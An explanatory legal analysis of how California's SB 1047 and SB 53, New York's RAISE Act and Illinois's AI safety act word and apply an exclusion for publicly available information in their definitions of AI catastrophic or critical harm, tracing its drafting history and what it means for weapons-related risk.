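# Exclusions for publicly available information in AI weapons-harm law

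## What the exclusion is and why it needs a baseline

Three American states, California, New York and Illinois, have enacted laws on the most powerful AI models. Each law requires the companies building such models to plan for specified disasters, including a model giving expert help to someone who is making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. Each law also contains a public-information exclusion, under which the risk does not count if the model only gave out information that the public could already get elsewhere.

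The exclusion has two well-known wordings, both from California. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, excluded harms from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than the large models the bill regulated, according to the final text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). SB 53, a 2025 act, excludes risks from information "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model, of any size, trained on broad data.

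Both wordings also contain the word "otherwise", which causes most of the difficulty. To apply the clause, one has to know or assume what a person could have found without the model, so reading the model's output is not enough.

### The four instruments

The California legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He asked for an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to *California’s SB 53*, an explainer from the policy organisation Future of Privacy Forum. On September 29, 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower successor and the first state statute aimed at frontier AI. SB 53 and the two acts that followed it define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

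New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version on December 19, 2025 and a rewritten one on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Most of it takes effect on the same day as New York's act, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), but developers' duties to publish a safety framework and hire auditors begin in January 2028.

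The three enacted laws word the exclusion identically. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* both repeat SB 53's clause, including the phrase about a substantially similar form.

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by December 2, 2026, when Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on the debate over whether Congress should override state laws. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would soften this by preempting only state laws less protective than the federal one, according to Broadband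 Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). If the final federal text had no exclusion for publicly available information, a state law with one would be less protective on that point, and its exclusion might be preempted.

### One chatbot, two answers

A gardener asks a chatbot how to prune her old apple tree, and it repeats, nearly word for word, a page from a pruning manual that any library holds. She then tells it that the tree leans against a wall, had a limb split last winter, and has not fruited for three years. The chatbot responds with advice that no published page contains, because it is specific to her tree. It tells her which limbs to remove now, which to leave until next year, and why the split one should stay for a while.

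How much the chatbot mattered depends first on the baseline, which is what the user had without it. That might be the library, the library and a search engine, or both of those and a neighbour who used to run an orchard. Someone has to choose the baseline, and that choice strongly affects the answer.

The counterfactual is either what would have happened without the chatbot or what would have been possible without it. She could have borrowed the manual, but perhaps the library is an hour away and she would have left the tree alone. In that case, the chatbot may have added a lot compared with what she would have done, even though repeating the page added almost nothing to what she could have done. Both Californian wordings use the word "accessible", which suggests that the baseline is what was possible.

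Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the baseline alone. With chances of success it is a subtraction:

uplift = P(success with the model and the baseline) − P(success with the baseline alone)

Suppose 40 of 100 gardeners with only the library get a good crop the following year, compared with 55 of 100 similar gardeners who also have the chatbot. The uplift is 15 percentage points. If both groups also had access to the neighbour with the orchard, and the numbers rose to 70 and 71, the uplift would be one percentage point, even though the chatbot had not changed. Uplift is always measured against a particular baseline, so an uplift figure means very little without its baseline.

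Marginal risk applies the same subtraction to harm. It is the risk with the model available minus the risk that other sources already create. If 10 in 100 gardeners kill the tree by following the manual and 12 in 100 kill it when they also have the chatbot, the total risk is 12 in 100 and the marginal risk is 2 in 100. Marginal risk can be negative if the chatbot helps people avoid bad cuts. With weapons, marginal risk covers more than uplift because it also depends on how many people want to cause harm and what other obstacles they face.

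The exclusion borrows from these ideas but matches none of them exactly. It compares information, whereas uplift compares what people manage to do. Suppose pruning were dangerous enough for a legislature to worry about. The exclusion would cover the chatbot's first answer, the manual page, even if the gardener would never have found the page herself and the uplift was therefore large. It would probably not cover the advice about her own tree, even if she would have worked it out alone within the week. This second result is less certain because the developer's lawyer could argue that the advice only applied the manual's public rules to a tree she had described. A lawyer on the other side would answer that applying them was the help she needed.

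SB 1047 and SB 53 also differ on whether other chatbots can be part of the baseline. If a smaller model, below SB 1047's thresholds, would have given her the same advice about the wall and the split limb, it could count as a public source under SB 1047, which removed only the models it regulated from the comparison. It could not count under SB 53, which leaves out all foundation models, whatever their size.

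### What a definitional exclusion does

In all four instruments the exclusion sits inside a definition. SB 1047's central term was "critical harm". It covered the creation or use of a CBRN weapon with mass casualties; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and crimes by poorly supervised models that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage; and other harms of similar gravity. The definition then listed a few exclusions, the first of which was for public information.

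An exclusion in a definition narrows every provision that uses the defined term, without itself imposing a duty or granting a permission. In SB 1047, the term was "critical harm", and nearly the whole bill depended on it. A developer had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm. To "materially enable" a harm is to play more than a trivial part in bringing it about. The developer had to assess the model for that capability before release and keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. It could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. It had to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably raised the risk, and a senior officer had to sign a yearly statement for the state's Attorney General. Some of the protection for employees who disclosed a danger also depended on the term.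 The exclusion for public information narrowed all these provisions, though none of them mentioned it.

The corresponding term in the enacted laws is "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish safety frameworks for catastrophic risk and summarise their assessments of it.

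Some of SB 53's requirements do not depend on the term. A developer must publish a new model's release date and intended uses regardless of the model's dangers. SB 53 also lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. Two of them do not use the term, so the exclusion does not affect them: tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numerical parameters that training adjusts), and loss of control of a model, when either results in death or injury.

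The exclusion also matters far more for weapons than for the other listed dangers, because it concerns information that a model outputs, and help with a weapon is mostly information. A model that steals money on its own initiative or escapes its developer's control does harm by acting, so it makes little sense to ask whether the information was already public. In SB 1047, the exclusion could also apply to cyberattacks, because the bill covered precise instructions for attacking critical infrastructure. SB 53 covers cyberattacks only when the model itself carries them out without meaningful human oversight.

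The clause also applies only within its own statute. SB 1047 expressly left other law in place, and the New York act adds its duties to those under other laws. A person injured by a weapon could still try an ordinary negligence claim against the developer. The public availability of the information would then presumably be one fact among many, since no definition would make it decisive.

### Liability laws and disclosure laws

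The exclusion's value to a developer depends on what the rest of the statute does. SB 1047 could stop a release, and the Attorney General could sue for damages, punitive damages and a court order. If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could also seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million.

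In a lawsuit of that kind, the exclusion could have decided the case. If the developer showed that an ordinary person could reasonably have found the information elsewhere, the harm would not have counted as a critical harm, and a claim based on it would have failed. Both sides would have had strong reasons to bring evidence about the baseline, and a judge or jury would have had to decide between them. Before release, the developer would have faced the same question as a forecast, estimating how much of a model's danger came from information people could already look up.

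New York started out closer to this approach. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, barred the deployment of models posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The 2026 rewrite repealed that text and replaced it with a disclosure law.

All three enacted laws are now disclosure laws. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes them as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None bars the release of a model because it is dangerous. California caps penalties at $1 million per violation. New York caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and Illinois copied those figures, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety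 Law* (2026).

The exclusion determines what a developer must record and report, and the developer is the first to interpret it. Suppose a weapon injures 60 people and its maker had used a frontier model. Under SB 53, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about is a critical safety incident, which the developer must report to California's Office of Emergency Services. But if the company's lawyers conclude that everything the model told the maker was already public in substantially similar form, then on that reading no catastrophic risk came about, and the developer has nothing to report under that heading. No court has to agree beforehand. A member of the public may also file a report, but would be unlikely to know what the model had said.

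The ban on false statements only partly closes this gap. It prohibits a frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, but the definition of that term contains the exclusion. The ban also exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a company that sincerely and reasonably believed the information was public would have a defence even if it was wrong.

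A developer under a disclosure law, however, has less to gain from the exclusion than a defendant facing damages. Adding a paragraph on weapons to a published risk assessment is a small burden, and the large companies were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them to. A framework can also use a stricter baseline than the statute's. All three laws require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and New York expressly penalises a failure to do so. A company that promised to count some risks from public information might therefore have to keep that promise, even if the statute lets it exclude them.

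## How SB 1047's wording changed in 2024

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024, and the Legislature printed eleven more versions before the bill reached Governor Newsom in September, according to LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024). The spring versions used a broader test, based on how much harder a disaster would be to cause without the model, and had no public-information exclusion. In June an Assembly committee replaced that test with the exclusion, and three phrases added by late August narrowed it.

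Wiener was the author of SB 1047, which in California means the legislator who carried the bill. Its sponsors, the outside organisations that promoted it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

| Date (2024) | Version | Operative words | What the model was compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 and April 8 | Senate versions | A hazardous capability enables harms "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model" | Probably a world with no covered models at all |
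| June 5 | First Assembly version | The same test, but "covered model" now carries the words "that does not qualify for a limited duty exemption" | A world that still contains the exempt covered models |
| June 18 | Assembly privacy committee's rewrite | Critical harm leaves out harms from information that is "otherwise publicly accessible" | Anything public, arguably including other AI models |
| August 22 | Last amended version, repeated in the final text | The information must be "otherwise reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person", and this must be "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative" | What an ordinary person can reasonably reach, including AI models too small for the bill to cover |

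### A test of difficulty

The Senate versions centered on the term "hazardous capability". In the April 8 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a covered model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to enable one of four kinds of harm in a way that would be significantly more difficult without access to a covered model. These harms were similar to the final bill's critical harms, except that cyberattacks and crimes by models counted only if they caused at least $500 million of damage. The same test appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the March 20 version for a hearing on April 2.

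To apply this test, a developer would have estimated how hard it was to cause one of these harms with the model and how hard it would be without any covered model. Only a large difference counted. If a harmful project would take a capable person 100 days without a covered model, a model that cut this to 30 days would almost certainly have had a hazardous capability, while one that cut it to 95 days probably would not. The bill did not define "significantly", so a cut to 75 days could have been disputed.

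This was close to uplift as defined earlier, but it measured effort rather than the chance of success. It also applied to anything a model could do, including answering questions, writing software and acting by itself.

This test did not treat public information specially, but it already excluded much of it. If a model repeated a page that anyone could find in a minute, the capability would not have counted, because the harm would have been about as hard to cause without the model. But if the information was scattered over a hundred specialist papers, a model that did the work of finding and combining them could have made the harm significantly easier to cause, even though every paper was public.

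The definition also did not specify for whom the task had to be harder. Without the model, a task may be slightly harder for a trained biologist but impossible for a beginner. The text was more specific about the model, since a capability counted even if outside experts had to modify the model to bring it out.

The phrase "a covered model" was also ambiguous. If it meant the model being assessed, a developer could have argued that its model made harm no easier to cause, because a rival's equally capable model was already on sale. If it meant any covered model, that argument failed, because the comparison also excluded the rival's model. The second reading fits the wording better, since the drafters wrote "a covered model" and not "that model".

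Under the April 8 version, a developer had to make this comparison before training, when it decided whether it could make a "positive safety determination". It therefore had to predict what difference a model that did not yet exist would make. The determination meant that the developer could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but it first had to put in place security measures, a means of shutting the model down and a written safety protocol.

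As a shortcut, a developer could make a positive safety determination if its model would score lower on the relevant benchmarks than a reference model and have no greater general capability. The reference could be a smaller model that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities, or another covered model whose developer had already made a positive determination. The second option let a developer rely on another developer's judgement.

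### The limited duty exemption

By mid-May, the bill's drafters had renamed the positive safety determination the "limited duty exemption". The June 5 version, the first after the bill moved to the Assembly, made the exemption easier to get. Developers had previously needed to be able to rule out a hazardous capability. Now they only had to provide "reasonable assurance", which did not mean full or practical certainty, that the model had no such capability and would not come close to having one.

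The same version changed the comparison. A harm now had to be significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model "that does not ...". The April baseline was a world with the web, libraries and small AI models, and the June version added every exempt covered model to it.

The drafters may only have wanted the baseline to include harmless models that already existed. But the change could have let risk build up in steps. Suppose an expert scores the difficulty of some harm at 100 when people have only the web and small models, and a drop of 30 points counts as significant. The first covered model lowers the difficulty to 80, a small enough drop to satisfy the margin of safety, so it gets an exemption. The second lowers it to 65. This is a drop of 35 from the original baseline, which would make it a hazardous capability, but a drop of only 15 from the June 5 baseline, which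 includes the first model, so the second model also gets an exemption. A third model that lowers the difficulty to 50 gets one for the same reason. Together the three models have halved the difficulty of the harm, though none has a hazardous capability under the June 5 wording.

The definition of hazardous capability was also circular. It depended on which models were exempt, and a model's exemption depended on whether it had a hazardous capability. This matters little for a harmless model, but the text can be read as either exempting a dangerous model or covering it.

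If the only covered model in the world made a weapon far easier to build, the definitions would have allowed two opposite answers about whether it was exempt. If the model is assumed not to be exempt, the comparison removes it and the weapon becomes much harder to build. The model therefore has a hazardous capability and does not qualify for the exemption. If the model is assumed to be exempt, it stays, because the comparison removes only models that are not exempt. The weapon becomes no harder to build, so the model has no hazardous capability and qualifies. A court would almost certainly have rejected the second answer because it would have allowed any model to be exempt, but the court would have had to rely on the bill's purpose to do so.

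None of this lasted long. The June 5 wording was in print for about two weeks.

### The Assembly committee's rewrite

On June 18 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection heard the bill and proposed to drop both the limited duty exemption and the test of difficulty. It gave its reasons in its analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which prints the old and new wording together.

The committee removed the exemption for two reasons. First, developers had to assess a model "before it exists". The committee quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and described a "perpetual catch-22" because a developer had to train the model to test it, but could not train it until tests showed that it qualified for the exemption. Second, the bill assumed that models above a certain amount of computing power were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of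 them completely.

The Chamber overstated the problem. Under the June 5 text, a developer without an exemption could still train a model if it first met the safety duties. The actual difficulty was that no developer could know in advance whether it could avoid those duties. Under the committee's solution, every developer of a covered model would have to meet them, which was presumably the opposite of what the Chamber wanted.

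Without the exemption, the words added on June 5 no longer referred to anything, so the definition needed rewriting anyway. The committee replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout. It also treated the test of difficulty as an exemption hidden in a definition, broad enough to have unintended consequences. For example, the committee reasoned that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that goes on a stabbing spree, because the person who made the model "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

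The example has two weaknesses. A single robot with a knife would be unlikely to cause $500 million of damage, the threshold for autonomous crimes in the version the committee was criticising. The committee's own amendments added mass casualties as an alternative. The example also assumes that the right comparison is with what the maker could have done on purpose. If the maker never wanted anyone hurt, nobody would have been stabbed without the model, so it is odd to say the harm would have been equally easy to cause without it.

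Still, the committee had found a real problem with the Senate's test, which worked poorly when a model committed a crime by itself. Most crimes that a model might commit this way are ones people already know how to commit. If a model stole $500 million through ordinary fraud, its developer could have argued that the theft would not have been significantly more difficult without the model. The test made sense when a model helped a person carry out a plan.

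The committee then asked what the comparison was for. Wiener and the sponsors said it was meant to cover information that a model could provide but that people "could easily [find] elsewhere", for instance online. The committee wrote an exclusion for that purpose alone. A harm would fall outside the definition of critical harm if it came from information that the model gave out and that was "otherwise publicly accessible". The clause did not include the word "easily", so information counted as public however hard it was to find.

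In the marked-up text, the exclusion replaced the paragraph about modifications by outside experts. The exclusion narrowed the new definition, whereas the earlier paragraph had widened the old one. The committee's version still covered modified copies of a model, which it called "covered model derivatives".

The committee called its own solution imperfect and gave two reasons. One was that advanced AI would in effect inherit some of the protections that the internet has under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Under Section 230, courts generally cannot treat an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provided, so a forum is usually not liable for what its users post. The comparison is loose, because a model composes its own words rather than carrying other people's. But the exclusion would have given a developer a similar defence under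 SB 1047, that the dangerous material was already public and the developer's product only passed it on. In one respect the defence was wider than Section 230, because it applied if the information was public anywhere, even if the model had not taken it from there.

The other reason was that information online may itself have come from an advanced AI. Suppose a model gives a user dangerous information that nobody had published, and the user posts it on a website. If a second model then gives out the same information, its developer can rely on the exclusion because the information is now publicly accessible. The first model's developer can perhaps do the same if someone asks that model again. Under the June wording, a developer might not have needed the website, since a chatbot open to everyone is arguably a public source. Two companies with similar chatbots could each have claimed the exclusion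 by pointing to the other's chatbot.

Wiener agreed to keep working on the clause. The committee's list of his commitments included "workshopping a narrow exemption" for critical harms related to the models' ability to produce information. The committee approved the amended bill 8 to 0, and the Legislature printed a new version on June 20.

### From a test of degree to a yes-or-no test

The rewrite changed both the kind of comparison and the range of things it applied to. The two tests can be set side by side:

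Senate test: a capability counts if (difficulty of the harm without a covered model) − (difficulty with the model) is significant

June exclusion: a harm does not count if the information that caused or enabled it was otherwise public

Under the Senate test, a developer could be well below the threshold, close to it or far above it, and the bill's safety margin relied on this range. The June exclusion either applied or did not, regardless of how much help the model gave.

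Under the Senate test, a model that took a minute to combine information scattered over a hundred specialist papers might well have had a hazardous capability. Under the June wording, the developer could argue that the harm did not count because each paper was public. Someone could answer that the combination was not public anywhere, but the June text did not settle which argument was right.

The June rewrite could also make the bill stricter. If a model supplied one unpublished detail that saved an expert an afternoon of work, that was too little help to count under the Senate test. After June it could count, because the detail was not public and the bill applied to harms that a model "caused or enabled", with no minimum amount of help.

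The comparison stopped applying to harms that did not come from information. If a model carried out a cyberattack or a theft by itself, its developer could no longer argue that a human could have done the same. The committee had wanted this result in its robot example.

The Senate versions compared capabilities, which a developer can test before release. The June exclusion instead concerned harms, which come from particular information in a particular case. Developers would still have had to apply the exclusion before release, because that was when they had to judge the risk of critical harm. Besides measuring what the model could do, they would have had to guess what information a future attacker would use and whether it would be public at the time.

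The two tests also require different evidence. Measuring a difference in difficulty means comparing people who have the model with people who do not, in trials that are slow and expensive. A careful search can often establish whether information is public. The June test was therefore cheaper to apply and more predictable for developers, but a search reveals little about how much the model helped.

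The rewrite may also have shifted the burden of proof. Under the Senate versions, the extra difficulty was part of what made a capability hazardous, so the Attorney General would probably have had to prove it. Courts often require the party relying on an exclusion, in this case the developer, to prove that it applies. The bill did not specify who had the burden.

### The August wording

The Assembly Judiciary Committee approved the bill on July 2 by 9 votes to 1, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), and the Legislature printed another version the next day. Wiener had promised to work with that committee on enforcement and whistleblower protection. The July version probably did not change the substance of the exclusion, since a sponsor's account of the August amendments describes the earlier exception as covering publicly accessible information, with no further limits.

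Nathan Calvin explained the amended wording in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. He was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. He wrote that the exclusion now covered only information reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person, not information that only people with highly specialised skills could get. As an example, he said that "expert synthesis of obscure virology papers to assemble and release a bioweapon" would now be a critical harm.

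Calvin presented this as a clarification. That fairly describes what the sponsors had meant, since they had told the committee in June that the clause was for information people could easily find elsewhere, but it understates the change to the text. The June clause did not specify how easy the information had to be to find, or for whom, so it could cover obscure public papers. Adding "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person" brought back part of what the Senate test had measured, which was how much work a member of the public would have to do to get the information. It also made the ordinary person the standard for comparison, where earlier versions had named no one. The new words concern access to information, not the skill to combine it, so Calvin's example depends on a generous reading of "accessible".

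These two phrases probably first appeared in the version of August 19. Calvin described them on August 15 and wrote that the bill's text would change in the following days, and the August 19 version was the next to come out. They were certainly in the version of August 22. The exclusion in that version is word for word the same as in the text the Legislature sent to the governor, according to the California Legislature's comparison of the two.

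The third phrase, "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative", entered the bill after the June 18 rewrite and no later than August 22. Calvin's overview does not mention it, but its purpose is fairly plain. It responds to the committee's second complaint by preventing a developer from pointing to a rival's covered model as the public source. It is less clear how the phrase applies to a web page that someone copied from a covered model, since the page is a source in its own right. AI models below the bill's thresholds stayed in the baseline.

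The phrase also returned to an idea from the spring. The Senate versions had assumed a hypothetical world without covered models, the June 5 version had allowed exempt ones in that world, and the June 18 rewrite had dropped the distinction. The August version again excluded all covered models, but only as sources of information.

The amendments also changed the harms the bill covered from those a model "caused or enabled" to those it "caused or materially enabled". Calvin gave the example of a bad actor who modifies a safe model to make it dangerous. If the person could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, and the developer's model did not help, the developer would not be responsible. The new wording restored a minimum amount of help for every kind of harm. The unpublished detail that saves an expert an afternoon would probably have fallen outside the bill again. However,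 "materially" sets a lower bar than "significantly more difficult", and in August it applied alongside the exclusion, so harm from information now had to meet both tests.

SB 1047's final, enrolled text has two exclusions besides the one for public information. One covers harms from a covered model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the other software's ability to cause the harm. The other covers harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. Both require comparing what happened with what would have happened without the developer's model, regardless of whether any information was public.

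The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a plain-language guide to the August text, explains the last of these in terms of a "but-for cause", meaning something without which the harm would not have happened. According to the guide, judges would in practice often look at whether the malicious actor could have caused the harm anyway, or would not have done so without the developer's activities. These two tests can give different answers, as the committee's robot shows. Its maker could have used a knife, so under the first test the harm was possible anyway. But if the maker had no wish to hurt anyone, the stabbings would not have occurred without the robot, so under the second test the developer is a cause. Lawyers usually mean the second test by "but-for cause", so the August text was unlikely to bring back the problem that the committee had removed.

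The same guide describes the public-information exclusion as limiting the bill to marginal risks, and gives "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable" as an example of what the bill leaves out. Calvin's example, expert synthesis of obscure papers, is not excluded. The two examples leave undecided how the sponsors' side would treat the great deal of information in between, such as what a science undergraduate could put together in a month of evenings.

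Other descriptions of the bill were less careful. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), which the campaign group issued to journalists in August, states that critical harm leaves out harms from AI outputs "if the information is already publicly available". This is roughly the June wording without the reference to an ordinary person, and with "already" in place of "otherwise". "Already" suggests that the information must have been public before the model gave it out, while "otherwise" suggests only that there is another way to get it. With "otherwise", a developer might be able to rely on a paper published after the model's answer but before the attack.

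Most of the August amendments dealt with matters other than the exclusion for publicly available information. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had proposed changes in a July 23 letter to the Assembly, including a shift from enforcement before any harm towards holding companies responsible for the catastrophes they cause, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported. Wiener said that the amendments took the company's concerns into account. One amendment limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. This affected the exclusion indirectly, because the parties to such a case can argue about the actual information and its sources, which is easier than arguing about everything a model might someday tell someone.

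### The veto

The Assembly passed the amended bill on August 28 and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reported that he had highlighted concerns about which models the bill covered, a complaint about its computing-power and cost thresholds.

The thresholds also affected the exclusion, because the August wording treated any model below them as a possible public source. If the Legislature had responded to the veto by extending the same bill to smaller models, those models could no longer have counted as public sources, and developers of the largest models would have had fewer sources to cite when claiming the exclusion.

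## The exclusion in the laws of California, New York and Illinois

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published it in June 2025, and Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out its recommendations. SB 53 had no public-information exclusion when an Assembly committee heard it in July, but it had one by September 5. New York and Illinois copied that clause the following year.

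### How the clause entered SB 53

In July 2025, SB 53 used a list of "dangerous capabilities" that was close to the enacted law's list of dangers but also covered assisting in a cyberattack. Its casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk was more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, which was higher than the enacted one. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a July 16 hearing, gives these definitions, which include no exclusions.

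Under that text, a developer whose model gave expert-level help with a weapon could not have excluded the risk just because a textbook contained the same information. The developer could still have argued that a textbook's contents do not "materially contribute" to an attack, but that argument would have concerned causation and would have been weak if the attacker had never opened the textbook.

The committee heard the bill again on September 11 and published a new analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). It listed thirteen ways legislators had narrowed the bill since July "to address opposition concerns". One was a group of new exemptions, including one for information "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source". The amendments had gone into print less than a week earlier, and the committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

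Several other changes made the exclusion more useful to developers. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, so no outsider would check how a developer applied the exclusion. They also exempted reasonable statements made in good faith from the ban on misleading statements. The enacted law also omits the July text's requirement that developers explain how they excluded any models from their safety protocols for posing no material catastrophic risk.

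Legislators also removed assistance with cyberattacks from the definition. Hacking advice would have been the other main kind of information the exclusion covered, so the exclusion now matters almost entirely for weapons.

The committee did not explain why the clause required a "substantially similar form" or why it ruled out foundation models as sources. The floor analysis, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), repeats the list of amendments without giving a reason. It is also unclear which opponent asked for the clause. Both analyses quote at length from a joint letter by the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the trade group TechNet. The extracts cover the size of regulated developers, companies that modify other companies' models, trade secrets, whistleblowers and penalties, but not public information.

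The working group's report may explain the words "foundation model". It recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning whether foundation models bring risks beyond those society already accepts from earlier technologies such as search engines. The clause uses the same baseline, a world without foundation models. The committee quoted this recommendation to explain the definition of catastrophic risk, but did not connect it with the exclusion.

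The committee's example may explain the phrase "substantially similar form". The committee wrote that a search engine might lead someone to information about dangerous pathogens, but a frontier model can synthesise the information and guide a user through applying it. If the danger is in the synthesis, an exclusion based only on whether the underlying facts were public would leave out the risk the committee described. Requiring a similar form makes that result less likely. This is an inference from the committee's reasoning, and the drafters may simply have wanted a phrase familiar to lawyers.

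### What changed from SB 1047's clause

SB 53 keeps "otherwise" and "publicly accessible" from the text that the Legislature passed in August 2024 but changes most of the rest.

| Element | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, and the New York and Illinois acts |
|---|---|---|
| What the exclusion removes | Harms that the information caused or materially enabled | Foreseeable and material risks from the information |
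| Ease of access | "reasonably publicly accessible" | "publicly accessible" |
| Whose access counts | "by an ordinary person" | Not specified |
| How closely the public version must match | Not specified | "in a substantially similar form" |
| Where the public version may come from | "from sources other than a covered model or covered model derivative" | "from a source other than a foundation model" |

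SB 53 widened the exclusion by dropping "reasonably" and "by an ordinary person", so a specialist paper that few people could find or follow may now count as public. It also narrowed the exclusion by requiring a substantially similar form and ruling out every foundation model as a source. SB 1047's sponsors had relied on the ordinary-person wording to keep expert synthesis of obscure papers within the bill. Under SB 53, whether the exclusion applies to such a synthesis depends on whether anything in a substantially similar form has already been published.

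Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 counts a weapon risk only if the model provides "expert-level assistance", so basic facts from an encyclopedia would probably not qualify even without the exclusion. The exclusion therefore matters mainly for expert-level help that is also public, such as a close paraphrase of a specialist paper. It is in these cases that the lack of any mention of an ordinary person in SB 53 makes a difference.

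SB 53 also changed the neighbouring exclusions. SB 1047 had excluded harms that the developer's own conduct did not cause or materially enable. SB 53 has no separate exclusion for these harms, but its definition covers only risks to which the developer's activities will "materially contribute". The law kept the exclusion for a model combined with other software and added one for lawful activity of the federal government.

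SB 53 contains the public-information exclusion twice. The version in the Business and Professions Code covers frontier models and applies to frameworks, reports and penalties. In AGORA's copy of the act, the version in the Labor Code applies to whistleblower protection and covers any foundation model of a frontier developer, including models trained with less computing power than a frontier model. Under both versions, the public source must be something other than a foundation model. If the exclusion ruled out only frontier models as sources, a company could defend a small model in a whistleblower case by pointing to a rival's small model as the public source.

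### How the clause reached New York

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York's legislature had already passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, three months before California's drafters added their exclusion for publicly available information. The version of the RAISE Act passed in June had no such exclusion.

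It dealt with causation instead. In AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), "critical harm" meant death or serious injury for at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a developer's model had caused or materially enabled. If another person had inflicted the harm, the developer was responsible only if three conditions held:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm.
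- The other person's conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities.
- The developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm through a different design, security measures or safety protocols.

This test would have applied to every weapon attack with a human attacker. Under the first condition, a developer could have argued that its model was not a substantial factor because the information was public and the attacker could easily have found it elsewhere. A court could still have found that the model was a substantial factor if the attacker had relied on it throughout and never looked elsewhere.

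New York's June test could also favour the developer where California's exclusion does not. If a model gave an attacker an unpublished detail despite every reasonable precaution, California's exclusion would not apply, because the detail was not public. The June text would have released the developer, because the developer could not reasonably have prevented the harm.

Governor Hochul wanted California's approach and reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it with California's text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. She and the sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a compromise. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) called her proposed amendments a complete rewrite, but reported that legislative leaders had strengthened them before she signed.

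New York often makes such changes through a chapter amendment. The governor signs the original bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass a second bill with the agreed changes. Legislators introduced this amendment on January 6, 2026, and it had passed both chambers by March 11, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York Legislature's *A. 9449* repeals the June article and replaces it with a new one that contains California's exclusion word for word. The companion Senate bill, S. 8828, has the same clause. Davis Wright Tremaine's April summary of the final law, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), gives the same wording.

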